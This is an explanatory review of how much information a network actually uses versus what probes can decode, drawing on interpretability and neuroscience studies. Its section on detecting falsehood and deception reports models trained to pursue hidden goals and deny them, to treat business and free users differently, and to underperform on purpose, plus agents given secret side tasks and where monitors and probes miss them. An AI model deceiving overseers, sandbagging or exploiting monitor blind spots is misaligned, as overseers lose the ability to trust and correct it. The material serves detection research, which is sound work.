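| First of three words | 512 tokens | 0.0% | 12.4% |

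The paper emphasises the 74% result, which is the highest of the four, but even the lowest is well above chance. In many cases the model answered wrongly although a linear readout of its last hidden state would have given the right answer.

To turn accuracy into information, Karim and colleagues use Fano's inequality. If M candidates are equally common and the model's error rate is ε, then

I(V;Y) ≥ log M − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1),

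where h(ε) is the entropy of a two-valued variable with probabilities ε and 1 − ε. The first term is the initial uncertainty about the right answer. The second is the uncertainty about whether the model is right, and the third is the most that can remain about which other candidate is right when it is wrong. In the first setting, M is 50 and ε is 0.745, so the used information is at least 0.64 bits out of a possible 5.64.

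This is only a lower bound, so it can't show that used information is low. Karim and colleagues write that high error implies low used information, but that doesn't follow. A network that always reports the opposite of an object's shape is wrong every time, yet its output carries the full bit about shape. To prove that information goes unused, they have a second result. For any probe f,

I(V;H) − I(V;Y) ≥ I(V;f(H)) − I(V;Y).

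If the probe's output carries more information about the right answer than the model's answer does, the difference is information missing from the model's answer. This comparison is valid, but it requires the actual value of I(V;Y), not a lower bound. A direct estimate would have to cover about 2,500 combinations of right answer and given answer, but each setting had only 800 prompts.

Applying Fano's formula to the probe's 73.9% gives 3.35 bits, about five times the model's 0.64. But the probe's figure covers only prompts the model got wrong, which invalidates the bound. Suppose the candidates are "apple" and "banana", and a model always answers "banana". It is wrong only when the answer is "apple", so a probe that ignores the hidden state and always predicts "apple" would score 100% on those errors. The formula would give 1 bit, although the probe uses no information from the hidden state.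 The log M term is correct only if all candidates are equally common, which may no longer be true among the errors. Karim and colleagues acknowledge this and call the figure a proxy. A formal comparison would score the probe and the model on the same prompts, including those the model got right.

The available information can be calculated without a probe. The prompt determines the right answer, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a language model's last state almost surely determines the prompt. The available information is therefore 5.64 bits at any distance, and routing efficiency is the used information divided by that constant. A decline in what a linear readout can extract explains the falling probe scores better than Karim and colleagues' argument that information decays as the filler gets longer.

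They also tested the model causally by taking activations from runs with random filler and putting them into runs with misleading filler. Replacing the output of some late attention layers made the right word more competitive, while replacing some late nonlinear stages made it less so. In another test, with 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the right assignment every 128 tokens raised accuracy on the first task from 0 to 399 out of 400, so the model can report the word when a copy is nearby. These tests reveal more about where the failure occurs than the ratio does, but their results are not in bits.

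### Reading a layer through the output matrix

*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer its own value for used information. A language model's output matrix normally turns the final state of the residual stream into scores, or logits, for the possible next tokens. In a method called the logit lens, an observer applies the same matrix to the state after an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing.

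Dai and colleagues run the model on a known text and compare three average losses in predicting its next token. L₀ is the loss from guessing by token frequency alone, L_probe is the loss of a linear probe trained on layer ℓ, and L_lens is the loss of the model's own output matrix at that layer. They define

D(ℓ) = L₀ − L_probe(ℓ),

U(ℓ) = L₀ − L_lens(ℓ),

G(ℓ) = D(ℓ) − U(ℓ) = L_lens(ℓ) − L_probe(ℓ).

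D is the decodable information score, an estimate of V-information for linear readouts. U, the used information score, is the same calculation for one fixed readout. It is negative if that readout does worse than guessing by frequency. G is the gap between D and U.

Dai and colleagues used these scores to study what training on particular texts changes inside a model. They trained the open language model Tulu2-7B on mathematics problems with solutions, then applied two reinforcement learning methods that rewarded it for reconstructing the solutions. Across all training methods, D changed by −0.10 to +0.05 nats. U changed much more, falling by as much as 0.83 nats in later layers after reinforcement learning. With one of these methods, U at the last layer fell by about 0.2 nats less for problems in the training set than for other problems, and D showed no comparable difference. They concluded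 that reinforcement learning mainly changed how the model reads out information, whereas ordinary training on the solutions changed both scores.

U can fall even if the model still uses as much of the information it contains, because U depends on the model's confidence as well as on how it ranks tokens. As with the overconfident probes earlier, a model that becomes overconfident gets a lower score even if its ranking stays the same. D would hardly change, because a newly trained probe adjusts its own confidence. This may matter here, since reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer tokens. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues trained another model, rewarding it mainly for correct final answers, until the entropy of its outputs had halved. U at the last layer fell by 0.53 nats.

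The gap in early layers has a different problem. Before any of this training, D was already positive there while U was below zero. The output matrix is suited to the way the last layer arranges information, and earlier layers may arrange it differently. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (x, 0), the next layer swaps them to give (0, x), and the output depends only on the second unit. A probe on the first layer recovers x completely, while the output matrix applied to that layer recovers nothing. G is as large as it can be, although the network uses all the information about x. Dai and colleagues recognise that such a mismatch causes part of the early gap, so they concentrate on how the scores change with training. Those changes could also occur because training rearranges the same information.

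U can also be too high, because a later layer may cancel something that the output matrix could have read earlier. At the last layer, however, U describes the model's actual output. The probe is usually the weaker readout there, so Dai and colleagues expect G to be negative.

A fixed matrix misses information that a layer arranges differently from the last layer. One possible remedy is a tuned lens, which adds a trained translation from each layer's arrangement to the last layer's. Dai and colleagues tried this and rejected it. They trained the translation to reproduce the model's final predictions, so it could do some of the computation that later layers normally do, and the measurement could count that computation as already done. With the tuned lens, U exceeded D at every layer. It also produced a difference of 0.196 nats between problems in the training set and others at the start of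 the network, where there should be little to distinguish them.

In activation patching between the original and the trained model, the effect of reinforcement learning appeared between layers 8 and 20 on one set of problems. On the other set, it appeared after layer 8 but could not be located more precisely. This evidence is causal, but it does not involve U.

### What survives into the output scores

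All these measures also depend on what counts as the output. In Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, models that process images and text answered questions such as "is there a blue sphere in the image?" with one word. The researchers trained linear probes to predict properties of the object in question from the hidden states and from the scores for the first word of the answer. These are their accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B:

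| What the probe received | Colour | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 100% | 89% |
| Scores for "yes" and "no" | 14% | 37% | 56% |
| Scores for all variants of "yes" and "no" | 36% | 54% | 65% |
| About as many top scores as the model has layers | 84% | 87% | 73% |
| Guessing | 12% | 33% | 50% |

The two scores that matter most for the answer revealed almost nothing about these properties, but a few dozen scores revealed the colour nearly as well as the best hidden layer did. They also revealed properties not mentioned in the question, such as the object's size when the question gave only its colour and shape. A probe given several hundred scores could also estimate the number of other objects. Its average error was 0.84, compared with 0.60 from the best hidden layer and 2.00 for the baseline.

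If the output is the word "yes" or "no", the used information can't exceed 1 bit, and the object's size counts as unused unless it affects the answer. If the output is the full list of scores, I(S;C) counts information about size as used even when it has no effect on the chosen word, because that information reaches the scores. At full precision the measure is almost useless, because nearly every condition would count as fully used. A language model has many more possible tokens than numbers in its state, so the complete scores normally determine almost everything about the last state, which in turn determines the input.

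### Adding an intervention

Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a response that transmits information from one that only correlates with the transmission. They suggest combining it with interventions on neurons, such as optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified cells on or off. Intervening is much easier in an artificial network, where a researcher can set any activation directly.

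One approach would be to draw a value s′ of the condition at random, independently of the input X, and change the layer so that it encodes s′. The researcher would then run the downstream network and measure

I(S′;C′|X),

the information that the new output C′ carries about the inserted value when we know the input. Because s′ has nothing to do with the input, any such information must come from the intervention. In network A, inserting a random shape in h1 gives 1 bit and inserting it in h5 gives 0. Inserting a random colour in h2 gives 0 as well, even if shape and colour are correlated in the inputs. In network B, inserting a random motion by adjusting h4 to suit the current h3 gives 1 bit.

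A researcher would still have to know how the layer encodes the condition, as with any intervention. Redundancy also makes the result depend on how many units the researcher changes. In network C, which outputs h1 OR h5, inserting a random shape in h1 alone affects the output only when h5 is 0, so the result is half a bit. Inserting the same shape in both units gives 1 bit.

The intervention also has to keep activations within the range that ordinary inputs produce. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, inserting random values in the dormant unit would change the output and so give a positive number of bits, although that unit is always zero in ordinary runs and carries no information. Drawing the values from ordinary runs would fix this for the dormant unit, but not for the direction halfway between the first two units. Along that direction, each inserted value can be ordinary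 while the resulting combination of activations never occurs in an ordinary run. The measure therefore needs a check on the whole layer as well as on the part the researcher changes.

Finally, a researcher who reported a number of bits would also have to report the frequencies of the inserted values and define the output. If the researcher inserted one shape 90% of the time, h1 in network A would give 0.47 bits instead of 1, although the network would be the same.

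## When is information the network does not use still valuable to an observer?

Information that a network does not use cannot explain its behaviour, but an observer can still use it to predict or detect something if it is dependably correlated with that thing. In network A, h5 copies the object's shape but has no outgoing connection, so an explanation of how the network works should leave it out. An observer who recorded only h5 could still predict every output correctly, because the output is also the shape.

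*Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on misaligned AI, applies this distinction to steering, which pushes activations along a chosen direction. A push that doesn't change a model's behaviour weakens the claim that the direction causes the behaviour, but the direction may still correlate with the behaviour and help to detect it. Researchers have used such correlations to find correct answers that language models don't give and to detect their false statements.

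### Correct answers that a model does not give

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a language model's answer was right. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on ten data sets and did not limit the length of the answers. Probes worked best at the end of the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, and less well at the end of the whole response.

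Each method's score was its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The output-based methods used either the probabilities of the words in the answer or the model's reply when asked whether its answer was correct.

| Data set | Mistral 7B: probe | Mistral 7B: best output-based method | Llama 3 8B: probe | Llama 3 8B: best output-based method |
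|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Pronouns | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The probe may succeed partly by recognising hard questions. On trivia, a probe applied at the end of the question scored 0.76 for Mistral, before the model had written any of its answer. Orgad and colleagues therefore also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one, which removes the effect of differences between questions. This raised Mistral's accuracy on all three tasks, with gains of 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of trivia questions, such as those where the model gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often.

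Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, based a definition of knowledge on comparisons within a question. For a scoring method S and a question q, they calculate

K = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q,a) > S(q,a′)],

where Ω contains every pair of a right answer a and a plausible wrong answer a′. K is the fraction of pairs that the method ranks correctly. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its hidden states gives a clearly higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities.

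The experiment used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Each model generated 1,000 answers to each question, and the right answer was added if the model had never produced it. A linear probe had a higher average K than any of three output scores for every model and type of question. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

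In one example, Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and the right answer, "Volvo Buses", almost none. The three output scores placed the right answer above the wrong one in two, three and five of the eight pairs, while the probe did so in all eight. In 9% of all questions, the probe placed the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

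The practical gain was much smaller than the gain in K. The models' standard answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the one of the 1,000 samples that the probe ranked highest raised this to 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%, so the probe often failed to pick a right answer when the samples included one.

### Did the probe find the answer or learn it?

A probe's training labels contain correct answers, so the probe might supply knowledge that the model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by testing on questions that were not in the training set. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that a person named in a training question was not the answer to a test question, and vice versa. Halving the training set from 2,000 questions to 1,000 barely changed the results, which suggests that the probe wasn't accumulating facts from its training set.

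They also trained mostly on questions the model could already answer, and paired each right answer with a wrong one to the same question. Otherwise, the probe might only learn to recognise questions the model usually answers correctly, which would not help it rank different answers to one question.

A probe can still learn general patterns from its training labels. Many musicians share a record company, so a probe could learn which companies are often the right answer. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the probe also did better on questions about spouses, where the same answer rarely recurs. It seems that the probe mostly learned from the training labels how the model's activations differ between right and wrong answers, and that the information about each answer came from the model.

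The output may still contain this information. Asking a model whether a proposed answer was correct ranked answers better than using the probability of generating them, especially in Llama. So the model can use some of the information to check an answer even when it doesn't use it to produce one. The comparison also favours the hidden states, because Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on them but did not train the three output scores. Their definition covers every score based on output probabilities, including a classifier trained on all those probabilities. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that a few dozen output scores can reveal an object's colour nearly as well as the best hidden layer, so a trained readout of the output might reduce the gap.

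### Reading the output as carefully as the layer

Ghorbani (2026) made this stricter comparison in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, using models that generate human movement from a written description. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. At each step, these models compute an estimate of the finished motion. Ghorbani tested whether activations early in the process predict the physics of the final motion better than the estimate does.

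The model computes the estimate from the layer's activations and the current noisy motion (one model also uses the text), so the estimate can't contain more information about the final motion than these inputs do together. A more successful probe on the layer may therefore only show that the layer is easier to read. The probe is evidence of hidden knowledge only if it beats an equally flexible and equally well-tuned probe on the estimate, or if adding the layer to the estimate improves that second probe. The latter test is a form of conditional V-information, with the estimate as the baseline.

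Ghorbani recorded 6,000 motions from two versions of the model MDM and 3,000 from the model MotionDiffuse, plus further sets with many jumps. These results are for the 50-step version of MDM, one fifth of the way through the process. R² is the share of a quantity's variation that a readout explains.

| Readout | Balance (R²) | Whether the body is in flight (AUROC) | Fall rate in jumps (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
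| Property calculated directly from the estimate | 0.784 | 0.876 | 0.152 |
| Linear probe on the layer | 0.850 | 0.977 | 0.374 |
| Tuned readout of the layer | 0.863 | 0.971 | 0.427 |
| Tuned readout of the estimate | 0.889 | 0.976 | 0.351 |
| Tuned readout of both | 0.889 | 0.972 | 0.428 |

The layer's advantage over the estimate in the first two rows disappears with a tuned readout of the estimate, so those rows are not good evidence that the layer contains information about balance and flight that the estimate lacks. Across all three models, adding a layer improved the prediction of balance or flight by at most 0.01. To check that the test could detect a small gain, Ghorbani added an artificial signal about balance to the activations, strong enough to raise R² by 0.005 in a linear readout, and the test detected it.

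The fall rate of jumps was the exception. Adding the layer raised R² by 0.077, and a formula in the study converts this to usable information:

½ ln[(1 − 0.351)/(1 − 0.428)] ≈ 0.063 nats.

The gain fell to 0.043 at two fifths of the process and below 0.02 at three fifths, as the estimate improved. The 1000-step version of MDM gave a similar result, but in MotionDiffuse the gain was only 0.025 and disappeared in one of two repeat fits. So for a short time, the tested readouts could get information from MDM's layers about how fast a jump will fall that they could not get from the estimate. Ghorbani did not test whether the model uses this information.

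Changing the amount of training data can also reverse such a comparison. With only 25 training descriptions, calculating balance directly from the estimate gave an R² of 0.783, compared with 0.757 for the tuned readout of the estimate and 0.617 for the tuned readout of the layer.

A weak readout can also make an input seem to lack information it contains. Esmati and colleagues found that linear probes could tell whether a video was physically plausible from a video model's activations but not from the compressed video. Ghorbani then measured the size of the change between frames in each region of the compressed video, and a linear probe on these measurements identified the plausible video in 77.9% of pairs. The information was already in the input, and the model may only have made it easier to read.

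An observer may therefore not need the hidden layer. When MDM's estimate showed a body floating in the air one fifth of the way through generation, the final motion also floated in about 80% of cases. Flagging motions by this rule caught 59% of floating motions in one version and 47% in the other. Restarting the flagged motions saved about as much computation as using a trained probe on a layer.

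The language-model studies show that a simple probe of a hidden layer can rank answers better than common output scores, which is useful to anyone who wants better answers. They did not include an equally careful readout of the output, so we don't know whether one would do as well. The same question remains open for Karim and colleagues' probes, which recovered correct answers to questions a model had got wrong.

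### Detecting falsehood and deception

A detector of false statements has to raise few false alarms, because most statements it checks will be honest. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced a linear deception probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. On role-playing responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe detected 86.7% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At these rates, if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about 92% of the alarms would be false.

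A probe's false-alarm rate can also rise in a new setting. *Position* tested probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on honest text with features that often accompany deception, such as sarcasm or reciting someone else's words. The probes often produced many false alarms.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe can have a high AUROC but a low detection rate. It tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification at a per-turn false-alarm rate of 2%, and only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. If false alarms were independent across turns, a harmless run of 20 turns would trigger at least one about a third of the time at the 2% rate.

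The agents in this test were Gemini models. A different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, processed records of what the agents had done, and its activations helped to identify the agents' behaviour even though they played no part in producing it.

The largest evaluation is in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 examples to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model itself treats as false. In most of these examples, the earlier text settles what is true. They then tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else as well. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

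On two sets of such tasks, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agents' actions without their reasoning. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the steps after the secret task began, the best probe for the largest Qwen model flagged a share 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a monitor based on another large model did. Steps before that point counted as harmless, so detecting the secret instructions alone would not have been enough to do well. However, the researchers set each threshold on the test data, so the false-alarm rate could differ in later use. On one set of tasks, they also had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to keep false alarms down.

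They also tested falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text alone. Eight models had been trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and the probe had to separate these denials from honest denials of goals that the models did not have. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the others, with a median of 0.908 across all eight. A score based only on the models' probabilities of admitting or denying the lie had a median of 0.913, so the probe showed no clear advantage over the output here.

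One of the eight models promoted a fictional company to business customers and behaved normally towards users of a free service. It denied having this goal when talking to either group.

| Test | AUROC | Detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe on role-playing | 0.963 | 86.7% | 1% |
| Falsification in *AgentDecept* | 0.979 | 56.8% | 2% |
| Denials to business customers, Hollinsworth and colleagues | 0.997 | 94% | 2% |
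| Denials to free users, same model | 0.75 | 2% | 2% |

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that when the model addresses free users, it acts as a persona that does not have the goal, and so treats its denial as true. The probe may then classify the statement correctly, but the observer can't learn from it that the model behaves differently towards other people. The lowest AUROC, 0.63, was for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. It rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

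### When the format gives the label away

A probe can score perfectly by detecting the source of its examples. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B questions from three tests, each meant to require a different kind of reasoning. A linear probe on layer 32 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from only one test, so the probe could have relied on the tests' vocabulary, subject or layout instead.

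Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted everything in the activations that they could linearly predict from the test, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and they concluded that the probe had detected only format. That conclusion is too strong, because the tests and the kinds of reasoning match one to one. Subtracting the effect of the test therefore makes the average activations almost equal for all three labels, and by the theorem behind LEACE, a linear probe can then barely tell the labels apart. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the probe had detected reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine information, and they leave a less drastic version to future work.

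The experiment shows that perfect accuracy can't distinguish between the two explanations. The probe was still almost perfect when the researchers kept only the two tests with four answer options, so the number of options was not the only cue. Steering between kinds of reasoning was not significantly more effective, statistically, than random pushes, but the researchers tried it on at most 15 questions.

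It is better to break the link between format and label before training. About three quarters of the examples in *Telling FIBS* end with an added question and reply. In one group, the question is whether the first answer was accurate. "Yes" is false after a false answer and true after a true one, and the reverse holds for "No". The label is therefore the XOR of the first answer's falsity and the reply, just as motion is the XOR of h3 and h4. Neither part predicts the label on its own, so a probe can't succeed by recognising only false answers or only the word "No". *Telling FIBS* also balances the labels and controls for conversation length.

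*Rift* (2026) controlled for length differently. Its prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers, so it padded the honest prompts with neutral words. A probe trained only on English still separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Padding rules out length as the cue, but the probe could be using other differences between the two kinds of prompt that remain after translation.

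### Which correlations hold in new settings?

A probe that works in one setting often doesn't work as well in another. When Orgad and colleagues tested their probes on data sets other than the one used for training, most did better than chance but rarely better than a score calculated from the model's output probabilities. They beat that score mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found no universal detector. On one data set, choosing a probe to suit the type of deception raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. At 0.374, the unsuitable probe did worse than guessing and tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

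For example, suppose an observer of the five-unit layer wants to predict network A's output from a single unit. Colour matches shape in 95% of the first set of objects but is independent of it in the second set. For network B, suppose that all the objects in the first set are smooth and half of those in the second set are rough.

| Unit the detector reads | Does the network use it? | Accuracy on the first objects | Accuracy on the second objects |
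|---|---|---|---|
| h2 in network A | no | 95% | 50% |
| h5 in network A | no | 100% | 100% |
| h1 in network A | yes | 100% | 100% |
| h4 in network B | yes | 100% | 50% |

The detector that reads h2 works only because colour and shape happen to go together in the first set of objects. It fails when they don't, even though the network hasn't changed. A deception probe that responds to sarcasm or role-playing would fail in the same way.

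The unused unit h5 still reliably predicts the output because both follow shape. But if further training changed how the network computes h1 but not h5, the output would follow h1, and h5 could stop predicting it. The advantage of reading information the network uses is that a detector that reads h1 would still work, because h1 determines the output.

The h4 detector shows the limit of that advantage. Network B always uses h4, and h4 equals the output when every object is smooth. When texture varies, the output also depends on h3, and h4 alone no longer helps predict it. A behaviour in a language model might likewise depend on several features, or on different features in different situations. A probe can also mix features that affect the output differently, as Tiwari and colleagues found with their truth probe, so only part of its signal may carry over to new situations.

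Intervening on the feature that a detector reads can give a reason to expect the detector to work in other settings, but it can't replace testing the detector there. The most informative test examples contain likely by-products of the behaviour without the behaviour itself, such as sarcasm that isn't meant to deceive, or the behaviour without those by-products.

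## Must information be used to count as a representation?

When someone reads a brain scan to detect lying or to look for consciousness in a coma patient, de-Wit and colleagues accept that the experimenter is the right receiver, so the signal only needs to inform the experimenter. But most neuroscientists want to know how the brain itself works, and de-Wit and colleagues argue that for this purpose activity is information only if another part of the brain can receive it. Others hold that a signal carries information whether or not anything receives it. The dispute matters because researchers who decode a condition from a layer or a brain area often go on to say that the activity represents the condition.

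### Information for a receiver

The paper's first example is a thermostat. A temperature gauge controls the current in a wire, and a heater runs whenever the current flows. In Claude Shannon's model of communication, the gauge is the transmitter, the wire is the channel and the heater is the receiver. If the heater is replaced with one that switches on or off each time a pulse of current arrives, the effect of a pulse depends on whether the heater was already running. With a third heater, only the precise timing of the pulses might matter. Someone who measures only the current can't tell which of these heaters it controls. So de-Wit and colleagues, adapting a phrase attributed to Gregory Bateson, require information to be a "difference that makes a difference to a receiver". They draw the same lesson from an encrypted message, which looks like noise to anyone without the key, and conclude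 that there is no objective information.

Some cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to edges. Neuroscientists often say that these cells represent edges, which assumes that other brain areas respond to the firing of individual cells. The next area, V2, might instead respond to a pattern across many cells, or to the timing of the first spikes. The word "edge" is also open to doubt, because the same responses might come from a filter that only approximates an edge detector, or from an efficient code for natural images. Some cells might instead signal that a line is shorter than higher areas had predicted.

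To choose between these readings, de-Wit and colleagues recommend recording from V1 and an area that receives its output, then testing which aspect of V1 activity best predicts activity in the receiving area. They praise a 2014 experiment by van Kerkoerle and colleagues on V1 and another visual area, V4. Inducing high-frequency activity in V1 increased activity in V4, while inducing low-frequency activity in V4 increased activity in V1. The experiment identifies a receiver and a property of the signal that affects it. A correlation between V1 activity and the animal's behaviour would be weaker evidence, because the motor areas that produce the behaviour probably don't receive signals directly from V1.

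Some signals are available only to the experimenter. For example, researchers often average the brain's electrical responses over many presentations of a stimulus, but the brain has no direct access to that average. Visual areas contain maps in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring places in view. An experimenter can use such a map to locate an object, but it is unclear how another brain area could respond to the fact that two cells are side by side. Researchers can reconstruct the map in V1 of DF, a brain-damaged patient who is severely impaired at judging where objects are relative to each other. So a readable map isn't enough for spatial judgement. However, DF's brain damage may have affected the areas that normally receive the map's signals, so healthy brains may still use them.

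### Information as a fact about a joint distribution

Ehrlich and colleagues, by contrast, say that information theory measures information "in an observer-independent way". The formula for I(S;R) depends only on how often each condition occurs with each response and has no term for a receiver. Tree rings, an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), carry information about a tree's age in this sense, although no part of the tree reads them. Likewise, h2 carries 1 bit about colour in network A, and anyone who knows the joint distribution will calculate the same figure.

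This view can also explain the examples that seem to count against it. As with h4 and h3, the encrypted text alone carries no information about the message, but the text and the key together determine it. Both facts hold for every receiver, whether or not they have the key. The second heater works the same way. Its new state is its old state XOR the pulse, so if the old state and the pulse are random and independent, the pulse alone carries no information about the new state, but the two together determine it. Receivers can also differ in computing power, but V-information is equally definite once we specify the family of readouts.

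The claim that no information is objective is therefore too strong. What a given receiver can extract from a signal is a fact about the receiver and the signal, and people can be right or wrong about it. But calling information "observer-independent" also needs qualification, because an analyst must choose the condition, the mix of inputs and the way of recording the response, and each choice can change the number of bits.

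Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "information". Ehrlich and colleagues use it for a statistical relation between variables, while de-Wit and colleagues use it for a signal that a transmitter influences and that influences a receiver. Colour in h2 is information only in the first sense, and neither group has a reason to deny this. They can still disagree about how strongly the statistical relation suggests a causal one, and about which of the two a claim about representation requires.

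### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, examine an inference that they call the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence of what the patterns represent. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Their reconstruction of the argument for the dictum runs roughly as follows:

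1. If a classifier can tell two conditions apart from the activity, the activity contains information about them.
2. If a group of neurons encodes a condition, there must be some way to decode it.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the rest of the brain can use.
4. A downstream neuron plausibly reads a group of neurons through a weighted sum, much as a linear classifier does.
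5. So if a linear classifier succeeds, the brain can probably use the information too, and the activity represents it.

Supporters of the dictum reject nonlinear classifiers as too powerful to serve as a proxy for the brain. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", because training finds whatever weighted sum separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses anything like it.

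Their main evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A linear classifier can decode the angle of a line from voxels in V1, even though a typical voxel is too large to distinguish the columns of cells that respond to particular angles. The classifier may be using slight biases in how voxels sample the columns, larger biases across the map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the stimulus. Nobody knows which, even though V1 is one of the best-understood areas of the brain.

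Decoding can also rank brain areas wrongly. Most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1, but one fMRI study classified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. In another study, a classifier could not identify individual faces from fMRI scans of certain face areas in macaques, although single-neuron recordings showed that the information was present there.

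These failures are partly due to the coarseness of fMRI. An observer can record every activation in an artificial network, but the objection to the fourth step still applies there. Network A's output is a weighted sum of the layer, with a weight of 1 on h1 and 0 on the other units. A probe for colour has the same form but puts its weight on h2. The probe can therefore closely resemble the real receiver, the output stage, and still read information that the receiver doesn't use. The resemblance shows that the output stage could report colour if it had different weights.

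*Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) says that activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. Linear decodability indicates only that a downstream neuron could read the information, provided it receives input from enough of the pattern. That condition may fail in V1. fMRI decoders often combine signals from the whole area, but, as de-Wit and colleagues point out, each part of V2 receives input from only a small region of V1.

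Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that what a decoder reveals depends on how researchers test it. A linear decoder can probably distinguish one photograph of a cat from one of a dog using activity in the retina, because the two images differ in many ways. The decoder is evidence that the activity separates the categories only if it also works on new cats and dogs. Even that wouldn't establish the area's role. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) note in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* that researchers might be able to classify images from retinal activity with a powerful enough decoder, but that this wouldn't make image classification the retina's main purpose.

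*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* describes a strong version of the dictum in research on language models, in which a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. An influential argument of this kind used probes on BERT's layers to suggest that the model recognises surface features first, then grammar, then meaning, like older language software. But a model need not use properties in the order in which they become easy to decode. Lasri and colleagues found that a noun's grammatical number was still decodable in BERT's last four layers, where erasing it no longer affected the choice of verb. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the general objection to probes that correlations are easy to find.

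### Decodable categories and reaction times

One response is to check whether the decoded information predicts behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues describe a study in which a classifier could decode a shape's category from two parts of the visual system. In the lateral occipital cortex, it succeeded only on trials where the person also answered correctly, while in the other area its success didn't depend on the person's answer. This suggests that only the information in the lateral occipital cortex guided the answers. Intersection information formalises a similar comparison. But Ritchie and colleagues don't think predicting behaviour is enough to show that the brain uses the decoded information, because that information may correlate with what the brain uses but be in a format the brain can't read out directly. They recommend testing whether the arrangement of the activity predicts behaviour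 in a way that fits a psychological model.

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, ran a test of this kind on two existing sets of fMRI scans, each from 15 people. The first group saw 92 objects on a white background, and the second saw 118 objects in natural scenes. At each location in the scanned areas, the researchers trained a linear classifier on a small cluster of voxels to separate, for example, animate from inanimate objects. They first measured how well each classifier worked on activity it had not been trained on.

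For the second test, they measured each object's distance from the classifier's boundary. An object near the boundary is ambiguous, so if people decide in a similar way, they should take longer to categorise it. For each distinction, a separate group of 50 people categorised the same pictures online, and the researchers looked for locations where greater distance went with faster responses.

| Distinction | Voxels where decodable | Voxels where distance predicted speed |
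|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first set | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate objects, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate, second set | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate objects, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for other objects |

Animacy was decodable throughout the ventral visual stream, the pathway most closely linked to recognising objects. The share of voxels related to reaction time grew from the pathway's early visual areas to its higher ones. In the second set of scans, animacy was also decodable in prefrontal cortex, but distance did not predict reaction time there.

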